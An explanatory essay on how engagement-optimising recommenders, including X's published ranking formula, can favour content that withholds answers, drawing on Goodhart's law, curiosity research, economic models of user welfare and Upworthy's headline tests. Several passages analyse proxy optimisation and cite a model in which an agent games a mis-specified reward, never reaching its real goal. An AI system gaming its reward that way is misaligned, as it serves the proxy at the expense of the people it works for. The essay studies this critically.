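# When recommenders optimise engagement: how holding a user's curiosity can displace satisfying it

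## Recommenders, Goodhart's law and the psychology of curiosity

A recommender chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video on YouTube or the films on Netflix's home page. The companies that run recommenders would mostly like to show people things they value. They can't measure value from server logs, so they train their recommenders to raise engagement, meaning behaviour that the logs record, such as clicks, watch time, replies, reshares and return visits. Engagement is used as a proxy, a measurable quantity that the companies optimise in place of the thing they want.

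The proxy is often decent, since people tend to click on what interests them and abandon what bores them. But it can also go wrong, and curiosity is one suspected reason. An item that raises a question and holds back the answer may keep a user clicking or watching longer than an item that just gives the answer. If so, the withholding item will look better in the log, and a system that learns from the log will show more items like it.

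### How a recommender works

Arvind Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the big platforms' recommenders are far more alike than different. The For You feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because X has published much of its code. The August 2026 release also included the parameters that weigh one signal against another, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

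A recommender starts with a quick pass that picks out a few hundred candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform each time someone opens the app would take far too long. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May, some candidates come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, a model turns the user's past engagement into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from blocked accounts.

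Retrieval already relies on a proxy, because the model has to learn from some record of what counted as a good match. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read from beginning to end, according to *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* in Tom's Guide. Finishing a post is then the proxy for whether it was worth finding. The practical effect is unclear. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, in IBTimes UK, noted that X had not disclosed how far the rollout had progressed or how much influence the new models had relative to the older signals.

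Next, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. X's documentation lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, sharing, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Narayanan describes the underlying logic as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. These actions serve as a proxy for what the user wants, but none of the fifteen directly measures whether the post told the user what they wanted to know. Platforms have other data, such as survey answers, but far less of it. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who said in 2016 that they trained on completed watches because those records were orders of magnitude more plentiful than ratings and surveys.

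The system then multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, after some adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling it. Most of the judgement lies in choosing how much weight to give each kind of engagement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives Twitter's earlier published weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, two posts cover the same news story. One states what happened, while the other hints at it, and people reply to ask what the author means.

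| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with replies at 13.5 | Score with replies at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States what happened | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.124 | 0.074 |
| Hints at what happened | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.050 |

With the published weights, the hinting post scores more than twice as high as the plain one, though far fewer people would like it. Cutting the reply weight to 1.0 reverses the order. The users and posts are the same in both columns, so the order changes only because someone has judged replies to be less valuable.

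Those views change a good deal. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language article on the code, that X valued copying a post's link at forty times a like in the August 2026 release. Some weights are negative. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, reported in a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 a few months later, against 0.708 for a like. A heavy penalty like this is a real safeguard because it lets users teach the system what they dislike, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued about an earlier version of the formula. But it only helps with posts that annoy people enough to make them say so.

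Finally, engineers revise the whole system through A/B tests. They give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, and the company keeps the version that does better on its chosen metrics. X's code supports such tests throughout. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the public release contains default settings, while X sets the live values as the system runs and can vary them between experiment groups.

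The test metric is also a proxy, and it matters more than the others because a change to the weights that fails the test will probably never reach the public. According to Narayanan, a common metric is the number of users in each group who open the app on a given day. He thinks that companies are pretty good at catching a feed that engages people for two hours and leaves them feeling bad, since some of those people soon stop coming back. Slower regret is much harder to catch, because someone may take six months to conclude that an entertaining app has done nothing for them, and by then the company has made many other changes. Few tests run that long, but one at Facebook did, and it found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term and lowered it over a year.

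### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know a later, shorter version, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern (1997): when a measure becomes the target, it stops being a good measure. Applied to recommenders, the law predicts that watch time may track value closely until someone tries to increase it, and less closely afterwards.

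Goodhart's law is more a slogan than a mechanism, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms behind it. Its examples involve school tests, wind speeds and cobras, and similar ones are easy to find in recommenders.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Watch time, say, reflects how much a video is worth to the viewer, plus accidents such as a tablet left playing in an empty kitchen. Choosing the videos with the highest M then selects for high value and also for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, the expected value of a video with score m is

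E[G | M = m] = m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(noise))

so when value and noise vary equally, half of any video's apparent lead is an accident. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. On the other hand, it does little damage. The chosen videos are still better than average, just less so than they look, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because a statistician can simply discount the high scores.

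Extremal Goodhart is worse, because optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among sessions of ten to forty minutes, a longer one may well mean a happier user. But a recommender that lengthens sessions will eventually have some users still watching at three in the morning, and more viewing could make them less happy. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because everything looked fine in the range where the engineers had data.

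In causal Goodhart, the organisation's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Facebook's notifications are probably an example. When people open an app unprompted, each visit is fair evidence that they wanted something from it. Once the company prompts them, visits increase without a matching increase in what people get out of visiting. This can happen even if the company fully understood the original relationship.

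Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Creators who learn that replies raise a post's score will write posts to attract replies, whether or not the conversation is any good. Publishing the weights makes this easier, a risk that the Knight Institute's piece on Twitter's formula also raised. X seems to be responding. On Mick's reading, its newer code labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and withholds the points such behaviour would normally earn. He could not confirm that the measure was active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

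A post titled *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected to this scheme, arguing that the regressional form hardly seems to be what Goodhart was talking about and that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful. The second objection partly holds for recommenders, since a publisher who knowingly writes misleading headlines and a video maker who has merely noticed that cliffhangers do well both count as adversarial. The categories still help to decide whom to blame. Regressional and extremal problems can arise simply because the system selects among items that people made in good faith. Causal problems start with the company, and adversarial problems start with the people who supply the items.

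El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak version of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, where it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large mismatches are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. If even a few items can hold people for hours while giving them next to nothing, a system that searches hard enough for engagement will tend to find them. The proof does not establish whether a given platform has such items, which would take data on both engagement and satisfaction.

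### Three senses of satisfaction

Satisfaction here means the user's own judgement, during or after use, that the time was worth spending. That judgement can change once use ends. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, which she enjoys in the moment and regrets later. He traces the problem to the feedback that platforms collect, because swiping and lingering are quick, automatic reactions and a feed built on them will cater to impulse. Economists would say that such a feed relies on revealed preference (what people's behaviour suggests they want) and neglects stated preference (what they say they want when asked).

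Enjoyment in the moment and endorsement afterwards are both about how the time felt. Getting one's question answered is different, and doesn't always coincide with either. A reader who clicks on a headline about the one food that cardiologists never eat learns that it is margarine, feels cheated and wishes she hadn't bothered. A viewer who finishes an episode on a cliffhanger has had a very good evening, even though his question is unanswered.

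The three senses produce different signals in user data. Enjoyment shows up quickly, in watch time. Endorsement shows up late and weakly, in surveys and in retention, the share of users who come back after a given period. An answered question produces almost no distinct signal, because users close the tab both when they have found out what they wanted to know and when they have given up looking.

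### Curiosity, wanting and liking

The best-known account of curiosity is economist George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Noticing the gap is uncomfortable, and the discomfort pushes them to close it.

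The same amount of missing information can make one person curious and not another, because people feel a gap relative to a reference point. Nor can people feel a gap in a subject they know nothing about. Someone who knows nothing about cricket will not wonder why the captain declared early, but someone who watched the first two days of the match might. Curiosity therefore needs partial knowledge, which a platform can estimate rather well from a record of everything a user has read or watched. Li and Tuzhilin later built a curiosity measure from such records. The theory also implies that curiosity about an item ends once the person has absorbed its contents, so a system that depends on curiosity needs either a steady supply of new gaps or items that never quite close the old ones.

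The drive to find something out is different from the pleasure of finding it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge made a similar distinction between wanting a reward, the pull that makes an animal or a person pursue it, and liking it, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep pursuing things they get little enjoyment from. Berridge studied rewards such as food and drugs, so applying his distinction to the next video in a feed is an extrapolation. If it does carry over, engagement data has a weakness, because a click is evidence of wanting and comes before the user can like or dislike the content. Watch time is a bit better, though a user who is waiting for a reveal is still wanting while they watch.

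People also enjoy some open questions. Readers pay for detective novels and complain when a friend gives away the murderer. Football fans who record a match go to some trouble to avoid learning the score. In cases like these, not knowing is much of the appeal, and people would call the time well spent both during and afterwards.

Li and Tuzhilin also take a favourable view of curiosity in recommenders, presenting it as something that draws people beyond familiar content and out of repetitive feeds. They cite research in which people treat how a product makes them feel as information about the product, so curiosity raises their opinion of it. The product may not deserve that higher opinion, but the burden of proof is on anyone who treats curiosity as a harm. An open question does no damage in itself, so a critic would have to show that the content that would answer it never arrived or wasn't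 worth the wait, and that users minded.

How much users mind being left curious probably depends on what they were led to expect. Readers expect the last chapter of a novel to explain things, and the author's reputation suffers if it doesn't. Users have no such expectation of a feed as a whole. Each item can raise a question without answering it, and the answer may appear in another item or not at all.

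### The sustained-curiosity loop

Put the pipeline and the psychology together and the result is a cycle, which one may call the sustained-curiosity loop:

1. An item opens an information gap and does not close it.
2. The user continues, by clicking, scrolling, watching or replying, in search of the payoff.
3. The system records the continuing as a success.
4. The system promotes similar items, to this user and to others like them.

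Step 3 describes ordinary practice. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), a study of when recommenders should stop pushing novel items, uses session continuation, or whether people keep interacting after a recommendation, as one of its stand-ins for user utility. The paper says this was because explicit satisfaction signals were unavailable, and acknowledges that such proxies do not directly measure subjective experience. In a cruder example from advertising, Narayanan describes how ads with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus persist because a tiny fraction of people click, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The ad system counts those clicks as success and does not account for everyone who recoiled.

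Step 4 only requires the model to learn that features shared by items that withhold answers predict more engagement, which it can do without any theory of curiosity. A better measure of attention would not necessarily help, because a post that people read to the end may answer their question in the last line or may end with "part two tomorrow". Tom's Guide made a related point about X's new models, that a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can.

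Still, the loop is only a possibility. In the loop, an item that satisfies people tends to end the session and so looks like a failure, but it may also bring them back the next day, and a company that tests for retention will notice. After a certain kind of headline has fooled them several times, users may well stop clicking on it or tap "not interested". If those taps lead X's model to predict more of them for similar posts, those posts will rank lower, because the predicted probability of a tap carries a heavy negative weight. Whether these effects outweigh the loop probably depends on the platform, the metric and the length of the test.

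### Divergence, cause and learning

The claim that a recommender hooks people by keeping their questions open is really three claims, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for all three.

Engagement diverges from satisfaction when people click, watch or reply more without finding the time better spent. Establishing this requires a separate measure of satisfaction, such as a survey, for the same items or the same users. Behavioural data alone is not enough, because people also spend long sessions on things they love.

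The causal claim is that unresolved curiosity made engagement diverge from user satisfaction, but many other things could do the same. Outrage raises replies, habit raises visits, and autoplay raises watch time even when the viewer is asleep. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing versions of one item that differ only in how much they withhold. Without that comparison, there should at least be evidence that people kept going in order to find something out, and that the effect faded when they got their answer.

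To say that a recommender learned to withhold answers is to say that the behaviour came from optimising its proxy, rather than from a designer or creator. Narayanan gives this claim some general support. He writes that platforms employ psychologists, but that very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the algorithms, which mostly look for patterns in behaviour. Yet he also insists that the effects people attribute to algorithms emerge from users, creators and software acting on each other. Designers choose the weights by hand. And creators held back answers long before feeds rewarded them for it. Li and Tuzhilin cite research from 1988 on commercials that conceal the sponsor's name until the end. So a feed full of teasers is weak evidence that the recommender learned to favour them. Stronger evidence would come from holding the supply of items and the weights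 fixed, and checking whether the ranking shifts towards items that withhold answers as the model trains. Outside researchers rarely have enough access to a live platform to run such a test.

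## Why maximising viewing can lower what viewers get from it

A company can make its users worse off by giving them more of what they watch, even if it doesn't want to exploit them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how this happens. Their platform wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe how long people stay and not how much they get out of it. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

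### The impulsive self and the reflective self

The model treats each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay, allowing for the risk that the impulsive self will take over again later. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and only its gains and losses count towards the user's utility, the economists' term for how well off someone is.

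Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- The value, v, is what the reflective self gets from an average item while it still wants to be there.
- The outside option, W, is what the user would have got from doing something else for the length of one item.
- The span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants more.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.

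A visit has two stages. For the first 1/(1 − q) items, on average, the reflective self is interested, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then it has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to impulse. This overstay lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been elsewhere. Adding the stages together gives

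Net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first line comes out negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app.

The second line goes up with both q and p, which is a problem for the platform because a longer visit may mean that people have found more to interest them or that they are finding it harder to stop. To illustrate, we can set v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and change only moreishness.

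| Moreishness | Items viewed | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who tracked only viewing would report steady progress until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. When only moreishness varies, viewing always peaks at exactly the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Just beyond that point, the user quits "cold turkey".

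They don't conclude that moreishness is always bad. Things that grab people are often enjoyable too, and in another of their examples an item's value rises with its moreishness. If it rises steeply enough, the user is best off with a moderate amount of moreishness. Viewing still peaks where the net value reaches zero.

### The tutorial that takes too long

Maximising viewing can lower utility even when the content isn't more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises viewing isn't the best on offer for users, at least one of two things is true: it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item.

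Raghavan (2022), in a summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives an example of long span combined with low value. Someone looking for a tutorial can quickly learn what they need from one clear video and leave. If the platform shows them several confusing videos instead, they watch for much longer and get less out of it.

The person in this example keeps watching on purpose, because they still don't know how to fix the tap. In the model's terms, their reflective self wants more, which seems to be the model's closest match to the sustained-curiosity loop. Teasers can also work through impulse, when someone taps on a headline before thinking about it, and a real feed probably involves both.

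The difference matters when collecting evidence, because the obvious checks for compulsive use would not flag the tutorial. A reminder to take a break prompts users to reconsider whether to stay. Those who were there only on impulse will leave, but someone who still wants an answer will dismiss the reminder. Asking people whether they stayed longer than they wanted to has the same weakness. In the model, their desired viewing is 1/(1 − q) items, which rises when answers are slow to arrive, so the frustrated learner reports no unwanted time.

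Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximising viewing is fairly safe. No item should be very moreish, and all items should have roughly the same value. More exactly, if moreishness never exceeds α and value always lies within β of some v₀, then the utility that users lose is at most

2β × (items viewed at the user's best option) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

which shrinks to nothing as α and β do. A feed that mixes real answers with teasers has a large β, so the guarantee is weak even if impulse plays no part.

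The model treats items as independent draws from a single distribution, a limitation that matters particularly for curiosity. It can't represent a fifth episode that makes the previous four worthwhile. Until someone fills in the values, it would represent a good serial and one that teases viewers endlessly in largely the same way.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform can fill its feed either with items that answer questions or with items that tease. Every item lasts 3 minutes, and the user values a minute spent elsewhere at 0.05, so each item takes time worth 0.15. Answering items are worth 1 each, and after each one the user continues with probability 0.5. Teasing items are worth only 0.1 each, but the user continues with probability 0.9, still hoping for an answer. The average number of items watched is 1 divided by the probability of stopping after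 each item.

| | Answering items | Teasing items |
|---|---|---|
| Items per visit | 2 | 10 |
| Minutes per visit | 6 | 30 |
| Total value of the items | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of the same time elsewhere | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Net value of the visit | 1.7 | −0.5 |

Watch time favours the teasers by five to one, though users would have been better off not opening the app.

The example assumes a user who expects more from the feed than it delivers, because the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would have foreseen the loss and stayed away. This assumption is unnecessary if a teasing item is worth 0.2 instead of 0.1, which gives the visit a net value of 0.5. A fully informed user with no other feed would then open the app, watch for half an hour, and get less than a third of what the answering feed would have given them in six minutes.

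### Whether retention corrects it

Platforms could argue that if a feed fails to satisfy its users, they will stop coming back and retention will fall. This is partly right, and the same example can show how far it holds.

Suppose that teased users return after each visit with probability 0.80, and that users who don't return are lost permanently. They then make 5 visits on average, for a total of 150 minutes. Visits to the answering feed last 6 minutes, so its users must average more than 25 visits to exceed that total, which requires a return probability above 0.96. Because its visits are a fifth as long, the answering feed must lose users at less than a fifth of the teasing feed's rate per visit.

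That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the answering feed loses 5% of its users after each visit and the teasing feed loses 20%. Over 20 visits, the answering feed's average user watches for 120 minutes and gains 34 in net value, while the teasing feed's average user watches for 150 minutes and loses 2.5. A company that maximises total viewing will still choose the teasing feed, even if it measures retention perfectly and waits as long as that takes.

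Most companies won't wait long enough to see the answering feed win. With a return probability of 0.98, it eventually produces 300 minutes of viewing, compared with 150 for the teasing feed. But if users have one chance to visit each day, its cumulative viewing doesn't overtake the teasing feed's until day 35, so a month-long A/B test would have favoured the teasing feed.

The defence is much stronger if the company counts visits instead of minutes. The answering feed then scores higher if its users return with probability above 0.80. Narayanan described the number of people who open the app on a given day as a common test metric, so counting visits may be closer to what many platforms do. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the length of visits with the number of people who visit at all. If users have different outside options, a more moreish feed will keep some of them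 for longer and drive others away, so the company should worry if visits get longer while fewer people visit.

Return visits are still imperfect evidence of satisfaction. Raghavan writes that they may reflect a combination of the impulsive and reflective selves. People open apps out of habit, or because a friend sent them a link, in which case the reflective self had no chance to refuse.

The threat of users leaving also protects them only up to a point. In the earlier table, the user who faces a moreishness of 0.8 has no reason to quit, because visiting is no worse than staying away. Yet a feed with no moreishness would have given that user a value of 4. The need to retain users protects them from feeds that are worse than nothing, but much less from feeds that are far worse than they could be, unless a competitor makes leaving more attractive by offering something better.

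### Whether people just want what they watch

A defender of revealed preference would object that if people keep watching, they presumably prefer it to whatever else they could be doing, and that a researcher who calls this a mistake may be substituting her own tastes for theirs. I think this objection deserves to be taken seriously, because there has always been so much condescension about popular entertainment.

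Kleinberg and colleagues compare a recommender to a host who serves crisps. A guest who empties the bowl may have enjoyed the crisps or may have wanted the host to take them away, and the host can't tell which from the bowl alone. The researchers also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media for a while did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. These results make it harder to treat hours of use as a measure of benefit.

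But this answer favours the reflective self over the impulsive one. Kleinberg and colleagues do so openly, and their formula gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. This seems too austere to me. Someone who spends an hour on cat videos and later says she should have been reading may be reporting guilt more than any real loss.

For withheld answers, there is a better reply that doesn't require two selves. The person with the confusing tutorials does prefer the next video to giving up. But the platform hasn't offered her the clear tutorial, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she would prefer it to another confusing one. To find out, the platform would have to offer both. One can therefore believe that people know what they want and still deny that watch time measures how well a feed serves them.

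### Offering a choice

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly shows a user two items, of which the user picks one or neither. Popular items please everybody a little, while niche items disappoint most people and delight a few. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something. If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never learns who those fans are. The paper finds that offering both kinds of item can reduce engagement surprisingly little.

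The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each type. It drops the niche item once the user's choices suggest they are less likely than a random user to be a fan. Because a popular item is always available, people who dislike the niche one lose little in the meantime. The size of this loss depends on the discount factor, which is how much the platform values the next interaction relative to the current one.

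| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

As the discount factor approaches 1, the policy also comes close to the highest utility that any policy could achieve. A patient platform could therefore give its users most of the utility they were missing, with little change in engagement.

The trade is so lopsided because engagement has a ceiling and utility doesn't. With the values behind this table, a user shown two popular items already picks one about 84% of the time, so even the most devoted fan can raise that by only 16 percentage points. The 53% is an average, though, and nearly all of it goes to a few people, while everyone else ends up about where they started. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item has a base value of 99 for that user in the model, against 1 for a popular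 item. Besbes and colleagues found a similar asymmetry over part of the range in simulations with less extreme distributions, and with a platform that didn't know the values in advance.

This model applies only partly to teasers. A direct answer to one person's question is a kind of niche item, worth a lot to that person and little to most others, and a platform that never shows it will never learn that. But the model assumes users always choose the option that is best for them, whereas teasers succeed because people can't judge them before clicking. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

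Kleinberg and colleagues also found that offering more options can leave users worse off. In a version of their model where users choose among several thumbnails, each additional thumbnail is another chance to trigger the impulsive self. If each does so with probability 0.2, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. In their calculations, the number of options that maximised viewing tended to be higher than the number that was best for users, although they constructed a case where the reverse was true. I therefore expect a choice to help most when people can tell from a title whether it leads to the answer they want, and least when every title promises an answer.

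### How general the problem is

These models describe specific set-ups, which their builders might have chosen to get the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, tried to prove something much broader. In their model, people care about a list of attributes, and a machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually more of one means less of another.

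Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy it optimises includes only the first two. As the platform moves resources towards them, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. If it continues until the last two reach zero, the total falls to about 14.1. A test before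 the total peaks would show a real improvement.

The main theorem concerns proxies that are continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they include. Optimising any such proxy will eventually push utility down to any level one cares to name, or below it, under two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the set of states that are affordable and at least that good is compact. Loosely, if one moves far enough in any direction, the world becomes either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
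2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on the proxy and on the level of utility.

The compactness condition is also necessary, in the sense that without it the guarantee fails for some proxy.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this establishes less than it seems to. The result depends heavily on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the example above they stop at zero, so a platform that began with a total of 12 would rise to 14.1 despite optimising the wrong thing. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, but a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

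Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. If both hold, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they are now. For a feed, the omitted attribute could be how often people find out what they wanted to know. The condition would then be that a feed which never told people what they wanted to know would be worse than today's, however long they watched it. I find that easy to believe, though it comes close to assuming the conclusion. All these results concern the end point of optimisation, not how quickly a platform gets there. Engineers may well change the metric long before then, which is one of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

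*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a failure that looks more like the loop. An agent has a final goal and an intermediate step that helps it get there. The proxy reward is large, M, for reaching the goal, but the proxy also mistakenly gives a small reward for the step. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, which brings its average reward below the M/20 it can get by staying at the step. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore never reaches the goal. The example is abstract, but searching is similarly a means to finding out, and a recommender that is rewarded for every minute of searching can score better by prolonging it.

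The points above leave open how much damage is done when a platform selects, say, the best few items out of several hundred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can depend on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Most of their theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If it is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring items fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If it follows a power law with a much thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, so the higher-scoring of the top items tend to meet the goal less well. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure remains excellent however strict the selection. By their rough rule for the bad cases, selecting less than the top half is risky with a correlation of 0.9, and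 selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user who gets addicted. The user's real taste is at 0.2 on a scale. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm shows an item and the user says whether they would have liked something higher or lower. To represent addiction, their answers drift towards whatever they have already seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings for how far the algorithm moves after each answer, and scored each one twice, once with the user's true susceptibility and once with a measure that underestimated it. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider high. The highest true score was 56,539, but the setting that scored best on the flawed measure had a true score of 986, less than 2% of that.

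I wouldn't put much weight on the size of this gap. Satisfaction in the simulation is roughly one over the squared distance between the item and the user's current taste, so even small misses lower the score sharply. A single perfect match would earn 100,000 points, more than the best setting's true score over all 100 rounds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They also note that once a deployed algorithm changes the people it serves, the discrepancy and the goal are probably not independent, in which case their theorems don't apply.

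## Headlines that withhold the answer: Upworthy and Facebook

Headlines are the simplest real case of the sustained-curiosity loop. The proxy is the click. A writer can open an information gap just by leaving out a fact. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", was one of the first publishers to learn from experiments how well this worked.

### How Upworthy chose its headlines

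Upworthy's writers looked for material already online that they thought could reach more people, and wrote new articles to promote it. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early example, in which Upworthy's founders replaced a video's plain caption about Zach Wahls speaking on family with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views. The new caption is more dramatic as well as less complete, so the views can't be attributed to curiosity alone.

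Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*, reconstructed Upworthy's method from its records and from interviews with seven current and former employees. For each article, writers and editors made several "packages", each with a headline and an image. The website's software then showed each visitor one package at random, next to or below whatever they were reading. Editors watched the clicks arrive on a dashboard and stopped the test when they had seen enough. They usually published the winning package but sometimes chose another. If they disliked all the results, they could adjust the packages and test again.

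The test favoured headlines that drew clicks, but in Upworthy's version of the loop a writer thought of each headline and an editor approved it. Upworthy's success is therefore poor evidence that a recommender can learn to withhold answers by itself.

The public archive covers every test from January 2013 to April 2015, 32,487 in all, with about five packages each. The tests assigned visitors to packages 538 million times and recorded 8.2 million clicks, a click rate of 1.5%. Researchers can see the text of each headline and whether two packages had the same image, but not how long visitors who clicked stayed on the article or whether they were glad they had clicked.

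About a fifth of the archive is also unreliable for studying cause and effect. Matias and colleagues later reported in a correction that 7,004 tests may not have assigned visitors at random. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic and may have shown all visitors the same package at any given time. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) now discourages causal research on tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014.

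### Whether vaguer headlines get more clicks

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used the archive to ask whether a headline does better when it reveals less. Earlier studies had mostly classed headlines as either summaries of the article or teasers, and their results conflicted. Of the nine results Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected, three significantly favoured summaries, two significantly favoured teasers, and four were inconclusive.

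They suspected that the conflict came from sorting headlines into two kinds when the difference is one of degree. According to information-gap theory, people lose interest when the gap in their knowledge is too large or too small. So they scored each headline for concreteness, or how easily a reader can picture what it describes. The score averages existing ratings of single words on a scale up to 5, where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Names of people and places automatically get 5. To check the method, they asked 176 people to rate 320 headlines. The human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.61, which is decent but far from perfect.

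They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests, keeping the image constant. This is close to the ideal experiment for the causal claim, because the same article appears with more or less information in its headline. The effect of concreteness depended on how concrete the other headlines in the test were. In their fitted model,

Change in log-odds of a click = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness of the test

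for a headline two standard deviations more concrete than its rival. The change is positive when the average is below about 2.9 and negative above it. At the extremes, the model predicts these click rates:

| Average concreteness of the test | Vaguer headline | More concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.06, the vaguest | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| About 4.4, the most concrete | 1.17% | 1.06% |

More detail significantly increased clicks in the 8.7% of tests with the vaguest headlines and significantly reduced them in the 50.9% with the most concrete. Upworthy's headlines were therefore more often too informative to maximise clicks than too vague, which gives some support to its editors' instincts.

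But the average effect was tiny. For a test with the typical average concreteness of 3.08, the formula gives the vaguer headline only about 1% more clicks. Even in the most concrete tests, the advantage is about one click per thousand views. The effect also varied between tests with a standard deviation of 0.37 in log-odds, much larger than any of these average effects, so an editor who knew only which headline was vaguer would have had little idea which would win.

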